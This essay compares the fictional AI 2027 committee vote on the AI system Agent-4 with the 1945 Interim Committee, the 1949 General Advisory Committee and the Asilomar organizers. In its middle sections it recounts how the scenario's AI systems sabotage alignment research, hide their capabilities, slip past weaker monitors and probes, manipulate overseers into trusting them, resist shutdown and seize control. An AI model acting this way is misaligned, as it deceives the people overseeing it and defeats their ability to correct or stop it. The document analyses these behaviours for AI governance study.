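# The AI 2027 slowdown vote compared with the Interim Committee, the AEC General Advisory Committee and the Asilomar organizers

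## The four bodies and how they are compared

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from April 2025, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using an AI system that the company's safety researchers suspect of working against them. The vote is 6–4 in both of the story's branches. In the race branch, the committee votes to continue, and the system's successors kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown branch, it votes to slow down, and the company finds proof that the system was deceiving them and shuts it off.

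The AI 2027 vote is fictional, but governments and scientists have left comparable choices to groups of about the same size. In 1945 the Interim Committee advised the US government on the use of the atomic bomb. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee (GAC) advised on whether to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1975 the organizers of a conference at Asilomar, California, drafted the terms on which biologists would resume a kind of genetic research that worried them.

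Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and are not making recommendations. In November 2025 they added a note that, when they published, 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario is a careful guess, so evidence of how committees behave has to come from committees that really sat, not from its vote.

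In AI 2027, the White House creates the Oversight Committee in October 2027 by expanding its contract with OpenBrain, the story's leading American AI company. The system in dispute, Agent-4, does most of OpenBrain's research. The researchers fear that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers meant to give it.

This can happen without anyone intending it. OpenBrain sets out the intended goals in a document called the Spec, then trains Agent-4 by scoring its behaviour on many tasks. Engineers don't write a neural network's goals directly, so they can only infer them from what the system does. Most of the score rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable statements the graders can't tell honest claims from ones that merely look honest, so they score both the same. In the scenario, this training gives Agent-4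 a drive to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it regards the Spec's other rules as an annoyance to work around. AI 2027 treats misalignment as a matter of degree. Agent-3, the previous model, is dishonest where nobody can check but has no plan against its makers. Agent-4 does have one, which makes the committee's task much harder because a system that hides its aims also distorts the evidence about them.

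### The Interim Committee, the GAC and the Asilomar organizers

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee in early May 1945 with President Truman's approval, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. It was to sit only until a permanent body took over. On 31 May its members considered a harmless demonstration of the atomic bomb but rejected it because the bomb might be a dud, and the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. On 1 June they advised using the bomb on Japan "as soon as possible", without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). They confirmed this advice on 21 June, after the four physicists on their Scientific Panel reported that they could propose no demonstration likely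 to end the war. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. The committee disbanded after Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs worked by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) puts the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at the equivalent of about 15,000 tons of high explosive and that of the Nagasaki bomb at about 21,000. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists of the 1940s called the Super, adds fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Its main fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fission bomb supplies the heat and pressure to ignite the deuterium, and a little tritium, a still heavier form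 of hydrogen that fuses more easily, helps start the reaction.

The practical difference is how large each weapon can be made. Fissile metal begins its chain reaction as soon as enough of it comes together, which makes very large fission bombs hard to build. Deuterium is cheap and stays inert until something ignites it, so a designer can keep adding more, and the energy grows in proportion. The majority of the General Advisory Committee (1949) expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the existing bomb and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. These ranges are consistent, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly as the cube root of the energy. The area therefore grows as the two-thirds power, and 100^(2/3) is about 22 while 1,000^(2/3) is 100. With the Hiroshima bomb as the baseline, a Super would release as much energy as 1.5 million to 15 million tons of high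 explosive.

The GAC, nine scientists and engineers who advised the AEC, took up the Super in the autumn of 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test. The AEC had asked whether it should immediately begin an "all-out" effort to develop the weapon. Eight members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had been one of the four physicists on the Scientific Panel, and none of them would endorse the effort. They divided over how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon. Six wanted an unqualified commitment never to make it, while two wanted the commitment to depend on how the Soviets responded to a proposal that both sides abstain. In the same report, they urged more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and studies of how to produce more fissile material, so they were not against nuclear weapons as such. In January 1950, Truman ordered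 work on the Super to continue.

The third case concerns recombinant DNA, which is DNA assembled from pieces of different organisms. Certain enzymes cut a DNA molecule so that its ends stick readily to other fragments. A researcher can join a foreign fragment to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*, which then copies the foreign piece each time it multiplies. By 1974 biologists had done this with DNA from a clawed frog. They worried because *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) conceded that the risk was only potential and that they had few data on whether it was real. They still asked scientists everywhere to join a moratorium,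 or temporary halt, on experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, or would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

The letter also called for an international meeting. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist whose name headed the letter, planned the meeting with David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer, and the US National Academy of Sciences sponsored it. According to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, the organizers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day, the participants argued over it section by section and voted on amendments by show of hands, and the organizers redrafted it after the meeting. The conclusion was that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. Some barriers were physical, such as sealed cabinets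 and air locks, and others were biological, namely bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few kinds of experiment, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most such research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. Legislators also proposed legal controls, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

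| Date | Case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1945 | Interim Committee | First meeting |
| 31 May – 1 June 1945 | Interim Committee | Members reject a demonstration and recommend use without warning |
| 21 June 1945 | Interim Committee | Members confirm the recommendation |
| 6 August 1945 | Interim Committee | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 29 August 1949 | GAC | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
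| 29–30 October 1949 | GAC | Members advise against an all-out effort on the Super |
| January 1950 | GAC | Truman orders work on the Super to go on |
| 26 July 1974 | Asilomar organizers | *Science* prints the call for a moratorium |
| 24–27 February 1975 | Asilomar organizers | The conference meets and agrees terms for resuming work |
| July 1976 | Asilomar organizers | NIH issues its guidelines |

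### Membership, information, authority and reversal

Membership means who has a say in a body's conclusion, and who chose those people. Attending meetings is not enough. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, attended several meetings of the Interim Committee without being a member, and the Scientific Panel advised it from outside. Asilomar is harder to classify because 155 people came and the participants voted. The five organizers are still the better match for a small committee, because they issued the invitations, wrote the text that the conference debated, and made the final changes to its wording. But their draft needed the approval of well over a hundred people, whereas the Oversight Committee can make its decision without any such vote.

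Information covers the exact wording of the question a body is asked and the evidence its members have when they answer. It excludes anything they learn later, even if that changes one's opinion of their judgement. The wording deserves as much attention as the evidence. If a minister asks a group how to use a weapon, its members may never discuss whether to use it.

There are two separate tests of authority. The first is whether a body's conclusions are binding, meaning that others must carry them out, or only advisory. The second is whether people follow them in practice. The results can differ, as with the 1974 moratorium, which bound nobody and drew protests from many scientists but which, according to the National Library of Medicine, laboratories observed universally.

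A reversal is a later change to a decision, whether made by the body itself, made by a superior, or brought about by gradual relaxation. The comparison records whether a reversal happened, who brought it about and how long it took. Reconsidering a decision and keeping it, as the Interim Committee did on 21 June, is not a reversal. Reversing a decision also does not undo its effects, such as the damage from a bomb already dropped. The GAC is a borderline case because its advice never became policy. Truman's order still counts as a reversal by a superior because it replaced the GAC's conclusion, though one could reasonably call it rejected advice and leave it out of the tally.

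### Using, starting, resuming

The three historical bodies were asked different questions, which limits how far their answers bear on one another or on Agent-4. The Interim Committee advised on using a weapon that was nearly finished. Two weeks before it first met, Groves reported in a memorandum, included in Burr's collection, that the first bomb should be ready about 1 August 1945 and that the target "was always expected to be Japan". The bomb's use was only one item on a long agenda. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes of eight meetings between 9 May and 19 July. At the last of these, three days after the first atomic test, the members present spent much of their time on a draft law for peacetime. The minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) for that day show them disagreeing about whether military officers should sit on the future atomic commission.

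The GAC advised on whether to develop the Super, a weapon that existed only in theory. Its members thought only a full test could show whether a design would work. The Asilomar organizers dealt with research that had already stopped. Their central question, according to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, was whether to end the pause and, if so, how to continue the work with the least risk.

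The Oversight Committee has to decide about a system already in use, with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working inside OpenBrain. None of the real bodies was in quite that position. Had the Interim Committee done nothing in 1945, the bomb would very probably have been dropped on Japan anyway. Had the GAC done nothing in 1949, there would have been no crash programme, at least until someone higher up demanded one. Had the Asilomar organizers done nothing in 1975, the moratorium would have continued for a while. If the Oversight Committee does nothing, Agent-4 keeps working. The cautious members of the GAC therefore only had to decline a proposal, whereas those of the Oversight Committee have to stop something their whole project depends on. This makes the GAC's refusal weaker evidence than it seems that ten people would vote to switch Agent-4 off. The Interim Committee's position was closer to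 the Oversight Committee's, and it let the plan go ahead.

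## The committee's vote in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting in mid-2025 and asking at each step what would probably happen next. They scrapped the finished draft and started again many times before they had a version they found plausible. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended measurable trends, such as the computing power used in training and AI systems' scores on standard tests. The year 2027 was harder because AI systems in the story begin to speed up AI research, and past trends stop being a reliable guide. The events of that year are roughly their median guess, and they think the same events could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster.

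AI 2027 sets the vote in October 2027, when its forecasts already depend on guessing the plans of AI systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. It compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has a record as a forecaster. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario that anticipated AI systems reasoning step by step in text, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million, though it also got many things wrong. His successes concerned technology and trade policy, so they are weaker evidence that he can predict how a committee would vote.

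### Warning signs in Agent-4

By September 2027 each copy of Agent-4 thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. OpenBrain makes a year's ordinary progress in its methods every week, and its human researchers can barely follow the work. The company relies on Agent-3 to test Agent-4. These tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's everyday tasks, so good results are poor evidence of how it behaves on those tasks.

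The suspicion starts with an experiment in which Agent-3 adds noise, or random disturbances, to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make a neural network worse at whatever it does, but the noisy copies do better on some alignment tasks, which are research tasks about giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. They don't improve on most other work. One explanation is that the undisturbed copies were holding back on alignment research and the noise interfered with that.

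OpenBrain also uses probes, which are classifiers that read a network's internal activity and flag patterns resembling known examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against humans. The probes often flag Agent-4 for topics that include deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about those topics when it does alignment research, so alarms during that work mean little. Some alarms come during unrelated tasks, but even these are hard to interpret because the probes are known for false positives.

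The third line of evidence is an experiment that tests OpenBrain's own methods. Researchers deliberately build hostile models, called model organisms, and try to correct them with the company's standard training. The models remain hostile after the training, and the company's tests don't detect it. So if Agent-4 were hostile, OpenBrain probably could not fix it or even notice. The experiment does not show whether Agent-4 is hostile.

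Any one of these findings could be an ordinary quirk of a system that nobody fully understands, but together they worry the alignment researchers, who circulate an internal memo. Their opponents answer that the probes and other tests raise false alarms, and that even a hostile Agent-4 could do little damage while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure datacentres. But the monitoring is limited. AI 2027 supposes in a footnote that OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, with a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, so it can check about a tenth of Agent-4's computation (1% divided by 10%). The monitor is also much less capable than Agent-4, which already handles the company's cybersecurity.

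The safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 until the team can run more tests. In the meantime, Agent-3 would help design a replacement that is easier to understand, even if less capable. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. They reach no decision in September. In the story, the researchers are right. Agent-4 is sabotaging the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec.

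### The leak and the amended contract

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The headline reads "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns", and the article also cites evaluations showing extreme abilities in persuasion and bioweapons work and the ability to automate most white-collar jobs. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments are furious to learn that OpenBrain had shown them only obsolete models. European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits demanding a pause.

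The White House was nervous before the leak because the speed of AI progress had repeatedly surprised it over the previous year. It now worries that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. It responds to all three concerns by tightening control over OpenBrain.

The government creates the Oversight Committee by amending its contract with OpenBrain, without a new law from Congress. The contract dates from 2026 and was made under other transaction authority, which lets agencies make deals outside the usual purchasing rules. In February 2027 the President had used the contract to tighten OpenBrain's security, though too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2. The amendment gives several government employees seats on the committee alongside the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's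 chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

Officials and OpenBrain had already agreed in August to have an emergency shutdown system for any datacentre where someone detected suspicious activity. The committee therefore seems to have had a way to stop Agent-4, at least on paper, and had to decide whether to use it.

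### The case for stopping, the case for continuing and the CEO's plan

The worried researchers ask the committee to end OpenBrain's internal use of Agent-4. They argue that progress is out of control, with a few weeks now bringing as much as several years used to, and that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Because the whole project depends on Agent-4, they see a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Their argument requires only a substantial probability that Agent-4 is hostile, because a takeover would be permanent and a mistaken pause would only delay OpenBrain.

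Other researchers and executives argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead over DeepCent. The government could protect the lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with physical attacks, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but opponents of a slowdown consider both options extreme and unlikely. Further tests on Agent-4 could settle the disagreement about the evidence, but not the one about which loss would be worse.

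The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise. Agent-4 would get additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring, and OpenBrain would carry on at almost full speed. This works only if the extra training changes Agent-4's goals and not just its behaviour in front of the graders. In a passage about Agent-3, AI 2027 illustrates the difficulty with a teenager who has learned to smile and nod when his parents lecture him about politics. More lectures have little effect on what he thinks. The problem is worse with Agent-4, which has a plan to protect. The additional monitoring has the weakness described above, since the monitors are less capable than Agent-4.

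### The vote to continue

In the race branch the committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4. OpenBrain says publicly that it is adding safety measures. In practice it edits the Spec and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. The warning signs that were the committee's evidence disappear, but the misalignment remains. The safety team has nowhere else to take its case. Its members keep looking for ways to catch Agent-4, but only about ten alignment researchers have access to the system, helped by copies of Agent-3.

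Agent-4 meanwhile designs its successor, Agent-5, around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Weaker AI systems flag some of its research as suspicious, and the alignment team sends more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it had ignored earlier ones. In November OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally "after some debate". Agent-5 is better at company politics than any group of humans and arranges for the committee to see evidence that favours trusting it. The committee is easy to persuade because, AI 2027 says, its members had decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, and nothing bad had happened since. The date is a slip, since the vote took place only in October, but the reasoning is believable. Each quiet week made the members more confident, although a patient hostile system would also have produced quiet weeks.

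China's leader, frightened both by the American lead and by his own researchers' warnings about misalignment, then offers the United States large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them.

*AI 2027* places the end of human control at about December 2027, two months or so after the committee's vote, and describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of deciding their own future. Agent-5 holds back from open revolt that month because humans could probably still switch it off. Between the vote and December, people have further opportunities to stop, including the decisions to use Agent-5 and to give it more autonomy, and the Chinese offer. Each time they choose to go on. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has almost complete control of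 OpenBrain's computing power. In 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart arrange a sham peace treaty and jointly design a new system, which kills nearly all humans in 2030.

### The vote to slow down

In the slowdown branch, the committee votes 6–4 to "slow down and reassess". AI 2027 attributes this to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. Both also exist in the race branch, since the two stories are identical up to the vote. AI 2027 therefore gives no new fact to explain why two members vote differently.

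The researchers wanted OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, but the resolution doesn't go that far because the faction that wants to move fast is still strong. The company first locks the shared memory, where Agent-4's copies had exchanged information as long lists of numbers that humans can't read. The copies now have to write to one another in English. Older, weaker models can read these messages quickly enough to help the alignment team search them for lies, which the team uses to train an AI lie detector. Earlier lie detectors had raised so many false alarms that companies ignored them.

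OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its expertise fivefold. They take versions of Agent-4 saved one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them from each other, and ask each the same questions about its past research. All the versions claim that the research is too complicated for humans to understand. The researchers know the field and keep asking for details. Because the isolated versions cannot agree on a story, their answers contradict one another. The researchers gradually work out that Agent-4 had largely solved mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's inner parts produce its behaviour, and had hidden this in order to use the knowledge to make the next system loyal to Agent-4.

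That is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. A footnote explains that this means enough for OpenBrain's leaders, and that most people would have needed far less. AI 2027 mentions no second committee vote, so the company's leaders may have made the most important decision themselves. Locking the memory was less disruptive than a shutdown, and it shows how a limited measure can produce evidence that a stalemated argument could not. It worked only because Agent-4 took no drastic action in the meantime.

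OpenBrain restarts its older models and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 still has bad goals, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way as Agent-4, but it cannot plot at length without someone noticing. According to a footnote, OpenBrain still uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because unaided humans can no longer keep up with the research. Agent-4 made AI research about 70 times faster than humans could manage alone, while Safer-1 makes it barely 20 times faster. By December DeepCent has caught up. The United States keeps an advantage in computing power because the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He has closed the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sold OpenBrain most of their computing power. In January, after training and studying many misaligned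 models, OpenBrain produces Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned.

In the more hopeful of the two endings, the committee's slowdown lasts about four months. In February 2028 the leaders ask Safer-3, the next system, for strategic options. It offers three: hold back and let China overtake them, race hard, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. The President consults his advisers and the Oversight Committee, then chooses to race. In April some safety researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain relies on Safer-4, a system far beyond human ability, but the company goes ahead. The story turns out well because the earlier work on alignment happened to succeed.

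### What the scenario leaves open

AI 2027 does not name the committee's members or its chair. It mentions "several government employees" but does not specify how many seats the company and the government each hold. It also gives no rule for breaking a tie, which a committee with an even number of members would need. The total of ten members comes only from adding the six votes and the four, so the committee would be larger if anyone abstained, was absent or had no vote. The chief executive suggests the compromise, but AI 2027 does not specify how he votes or whether he has a vote.

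The two branches also describe the question differently. In one, the members vote on whether to continue using Agent-4, and in the other, on whether to slow down and reassess. A member who opposed an immediate shutdown could reasonably have supported reassessing, so the exact wording of the motion might affect the result. AI 2027 does not discuss this or identify who drafted the motion.

In the slowdown branch, the government and OpenBrain enlarge the Oversight Committee in November 2027, because the leaders of the companies that OpenBrain absorbs ask for a share of power in return for their cooperation. The new committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It approves changes to the Spec, and its formal orders take priority over any single leader's. To stop members from using the AI to plot against each other, everyone on the committee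 can read the logs of everyone's conversations with it. None of these rules applied when the smaller October committee voted on Agent-4.

By 2028 the enlarged committee controls systems that could decide an election. Some members want the AI to give the sitting government more help than its opponents. Enough members vote for equal treatment to keep the campaign mostly fair, partly out of principle and partly because colleagues might go to the press. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow.

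### What the authors say about their own story

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the same branching point and asked what would most likely keep humans in control. The 6–4 vote to continue was therefore part of their best guess, while the 6–4 vote to slow down was the starting point they needed for a hopeful ending. Together, the two votes are not an estimate that such a committee would be evenly split.

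AI 2027 recommends neither ending, but it says slowing down is a better choice than racing. It rejects many of the other decisions in both endings and says the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. It describes that ending as muddling through with luck, intense work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It adds that, judging by private conversations, most people at the leading AI companies don't expect to need to slow down. Some of those people would sit on a committee like this one. Kokotajlo has also said that the scenario shows an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists, and that a competent government would act differently.

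The committee might also never face the question. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, because it is already somewhat better than humans at the relevant work, and leaves open how much effort a real company would put into looking. But it also mentions that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic.

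*AI 2027* also warns about the enlarged committee's power. It predicts that people would eventually realise how much power the committee's control of the AI gives it and demand that it hand this power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to give way or use the AI to subvert democracy, and if it subverted democracy it could probably keep power indefinitely. *AI 2027* describes both outcomes as plausible. A footnote compares the committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, a generation of planners able to shape all their descendants as they please. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

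### Would the vote go this way?

The most serious objection to the vote is that Agent-4 plays little part in it. A system that runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and its security would have both the motive and the opportunity to influence the vote or resist its result. Kokotajlo called this the best objection the team had received and gave several answers. Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get the result it wants. The committee might decide, out of Agent-4's sight, to lock the shared memory, and act before it could respond. Moving against the company earlier, while people were still collecting evidence, would have been very risky for Agent-4. None of the players in the team's tabletop exercises had an AI behave as the critic described.

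The claim that Agent-4 is poor at politics is hard to reconcile with the leaked article in the story, which already cites evaluations showing off-the-charts powers of persuasion. The critic pointed out that locking the memory would take planning and testing that would be hard to hide from the system in charge of cybersecurity. Doing nothing would also be risky for Agent-4 if the committee had a real chance of voting to slow down. Kokotajlo's best reply concedes much of the point. In the race branch, the AI does talk its overseers into trusting it, so the objection can be taken as a reason to think the slowdown branch less likely. On that reading, the cautious majority is the less believable of the two results, which fits the order in which they were written.

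Critics have also doubted that a single company would be so far ahead. In the original story, OpenBrain's nearest American rivals trail it by several months, so the committee has to choose between Agent-4 and a much weaker model. In 2026 a researcher working with the AI Futures Project, the non-profit group behind the scenario, published a version in which two rivals are only one month behind. It also drops the assumption that Agent-4 would accept being shut down, and assumes a somewhat more competent government.

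In that scenario, the President makes the decision instead of a committee of ten. After the memo leaks, he has OpenBrain's Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. The results are ambiguous, but the department and other experts judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The government creates an Oversight Committee only afterwards. Competition makes the country less cautious in some respects, since one company rushes out a system that causes four deaths in a hospital. But it also provides a second system that can test the suspect one and take over its work, which the committee of October 2027 did not have. Agent-4 does not submit, and the crisis ends in a bargain that leaves humanity the Earth and a quarter of the resources in space. A decision to shut down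 such a system may therefore settle much less than it appears to.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the team published the policy proposal it had promised in 2025. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo from the original group wrote *AI 2040* with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In the AI Futures Project's announcement, also titled *AI 2040*, they present the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and subtitle it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In their story, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would have arrived in 2030 without intervention, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040.

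The plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in the open, whereas in the two-branch scenario they race in secret. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders can check their safety work. The slowdown would still bring enormous change. According to the interview summary, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

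In October 2027, opponents of a slowdown told the committee that a treaty was too extreme and too unlikely to count on. That left its ten members to choose between trusting Agent-4 and falling behind DeepCent. Plan A takes up the treaty option. With an agreement already in force, a committee could vote to stop without giving up its country's lead. The difficulty would be getting governments to agree before a crisis forced them to. One early commenter on *AI 2040* thought much of it too strange to persuade politicians. Kokotajlo told Axios that he still thought it right to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

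## Who sits on each body and how ten votes divide

*AI 2027* leaves its ten voters anonymous, so a reader can't tell what any of them stands to gain or lose. Full rosters survive for the three real bodies. The table gives each member's main post at the time and also lists the Scientific Panel.

| Body | Member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee, 1945 | Henry Stimson (chairman) | Secretary of War |
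| | George Harrison (alternate chairman) | Stimson's assistant; president of New York Life Insurance |
| | James Byrnes | Truman's representative, about to become Secretary of State |
| | Ralph Bard | Under Secretary of the Navy |
| | William Clayton | Assistant Secretary of State for economic affairs |
| | Vannevar Bush | Director of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development |
| | James Conant | President of Harvard; Bush's deputy |
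| | Karl Compton | President of MIT |
| Scientific Panel, 1945 | J. Robert Oppenheimer | Director of Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory |
| | Enrico Fermi | Physicist at Los Alamos |
| | Ernest Lawrence | Director of the Radiation Laboratory, Berkeley |
| | Arthur Compton | Head of the Metallurgical Laboratory, Chicago |
| GAC, 1949 | J. Robert Oppenheimer (chairman) | Director of the Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
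| | James Conant | President of Harvard |
| | Enrico Fermi | Physicist, University of Chicago |
| | I. I. Rabi | Physicist, Columbia University |
| | Lee DuBridge | President of Caltech |
| | Cyril Smith | Metallurgist, University of Chicago |
| | Hartley Rowe | Engineer and executive, United Fruit |
| | Oliver Buckley | Physicist, head of Bell Laboratories |
| | Glenn Seaborg | Chemist, University of California, Berkeley |
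| Asilomar organizers, 1975 | Paul Berg (chairman) | Biochemist, Stanford |
| | David Baltimore | Virologist, MIT |
| | Sydney Brenner | Molecular biologist, Cambridge, England |
| | Richard Roblin | Microbiologist, Harvard Medical School |
| | Maxine Singer | Biochemist, National Institutes of Health |

### Who chose the members

Stimson chose the members of the Interim Committee, and Byrnes represented Truman on it. Conant was also a member, and according to Galison and Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989), his unease about postwar nuclear weapons helped push Stimson to set up the committee. Five of the eight members held government posts or represented the President, and the other three were leaders of wartime science.

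General Groves later said the Interim Committee existed less for its advice than to make the public believe that the decision came from "a group of individuals well removed from the immediate influence of men in uniform", as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The members were civilians, but their chairman ran the War Department. According to the museum, the Scientific Panel was also meant to calm project scientists who objected to using the bomb, as well as to supply expertise.

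Truman also appointed the GAC. Buckley joined in 1948, and the other eight had served since December 1946. The members repeatedly chose Oppenheimer as chairman, usually on Conant's nomination. The National Academy of Sciences turned to Berg for the Asilomar meeting, and he gathered colleagues who knew the field.

Three men took part in both nuclear cases. Conant sat on the Interim Committee and the GAC, and Oppenheimer and Fermi moved from the Scientific Panel to the GAC. During the GAC's debate on the Super, Conant complained that he seemed to be watching "the same film, and a punk one, for the second time". The Scientific Panel's other two members, who were not on the GAC, supported the Super. Lawrence campaigned for it in 1949, and Arthur Compton had come round to it about a year earlier, so the panel that had reported together in June 1945 was now evenly divided. Arthur's brother Karl,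 who had sat on the Interim Committee, wrote to Truman in November 1949 urging him to build the Super.

Seaborg, the GAC's absent member, also had a history with the Interim Committee. In *A Chemist in the White House*, he recalls signing the Franck Report of June 1945, in which seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island. Harrison passed the report to the Scientific Panel, which favoured military use. The two nuclear committees are therefore not independent tests of how small groups behave, because so many of the same people were involved in both and brought the same quarrels with them.

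### Members with something at stake

People usually call a committee member independent when the member has no stake in the result, but the word can also mean that the member reaches a judgement without relying on colleagues. The real rosters show that a member can easily have one kind of independence without the other.

The Scientific Panel's members stood to gain from more atomic research because they led or worked in the laboratories that would do it. In mid-June 1945, as Galison and Bernstein recount, they told the government that about a billion dollars a year "seems appropriate" and listed research on the Super first among weapons work. By late September, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the same four men advised against developing the Super. Arthur Compton wrote that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won through the human disaster its determined use would cause. Their interest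 in funding did not decide their advice, since they opposed the most ambitious project on offer.

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee heard from four senior executives, one each from Westinghouse, Du Pont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman. Their companies had built or run much of the project's equipment and plants, and the committee wanted to know how quickly other countries could do the same. The executives had an interest in future contracts but no vote. Industry's interest was not always strong. In 1949 Seaborg thought that building reactors for the Super would take "a strong effort" to get Du Pont "back into the game".

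Both company men on the GAC, Rowe and Buckley, had votes. Rowe's employer, United Fruit, was a banana company with no evident financial interest in whether the United States built a hydrogen bomb. But Rowe had worked under Conant for part of the war and under Oppenheimer at Los Alamos in its last year, so he had strong personal reasons to trust the two most influential people in the room. Galison and Bernstein describe him and Buckley as often deferring to the scientists. Still, Rowe objected to the Super in the discussion, and in December he wrote to Oppenheimer with his own reasons, including that he did not believe such a weapon could strengthen a democracy.

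According to its minutes for 19 July 1945, the Interim Committee wanted members of a permanent atomic commission to receive a daily allowance instead of a salary, to protect them from political pressure, and agreed that none should represent a particular agency or interest. The draft law nevertheless reserved four of the nine seats for Army and Navy officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians, while Groves suggested that some commissioners should have military experience without representing the services. Members of the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, by contrast, represent the company and the government.

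The Asilomar organizers were judging research in their own field. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli* but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. The moratorium he proposed in 1974 covered such work. The organizers had a professional interest in resuming, but also in avoiding an accident that would discredit their field or bring in outside regulators. They proposed a pause followed by a careful restart, which served both interests. Their willingness to stop for a while is evidence that people can restrain their own work, but it is weaker evidence that people will give something up for good, because the organizers could do other experiments in the meantime and expected to return to these.

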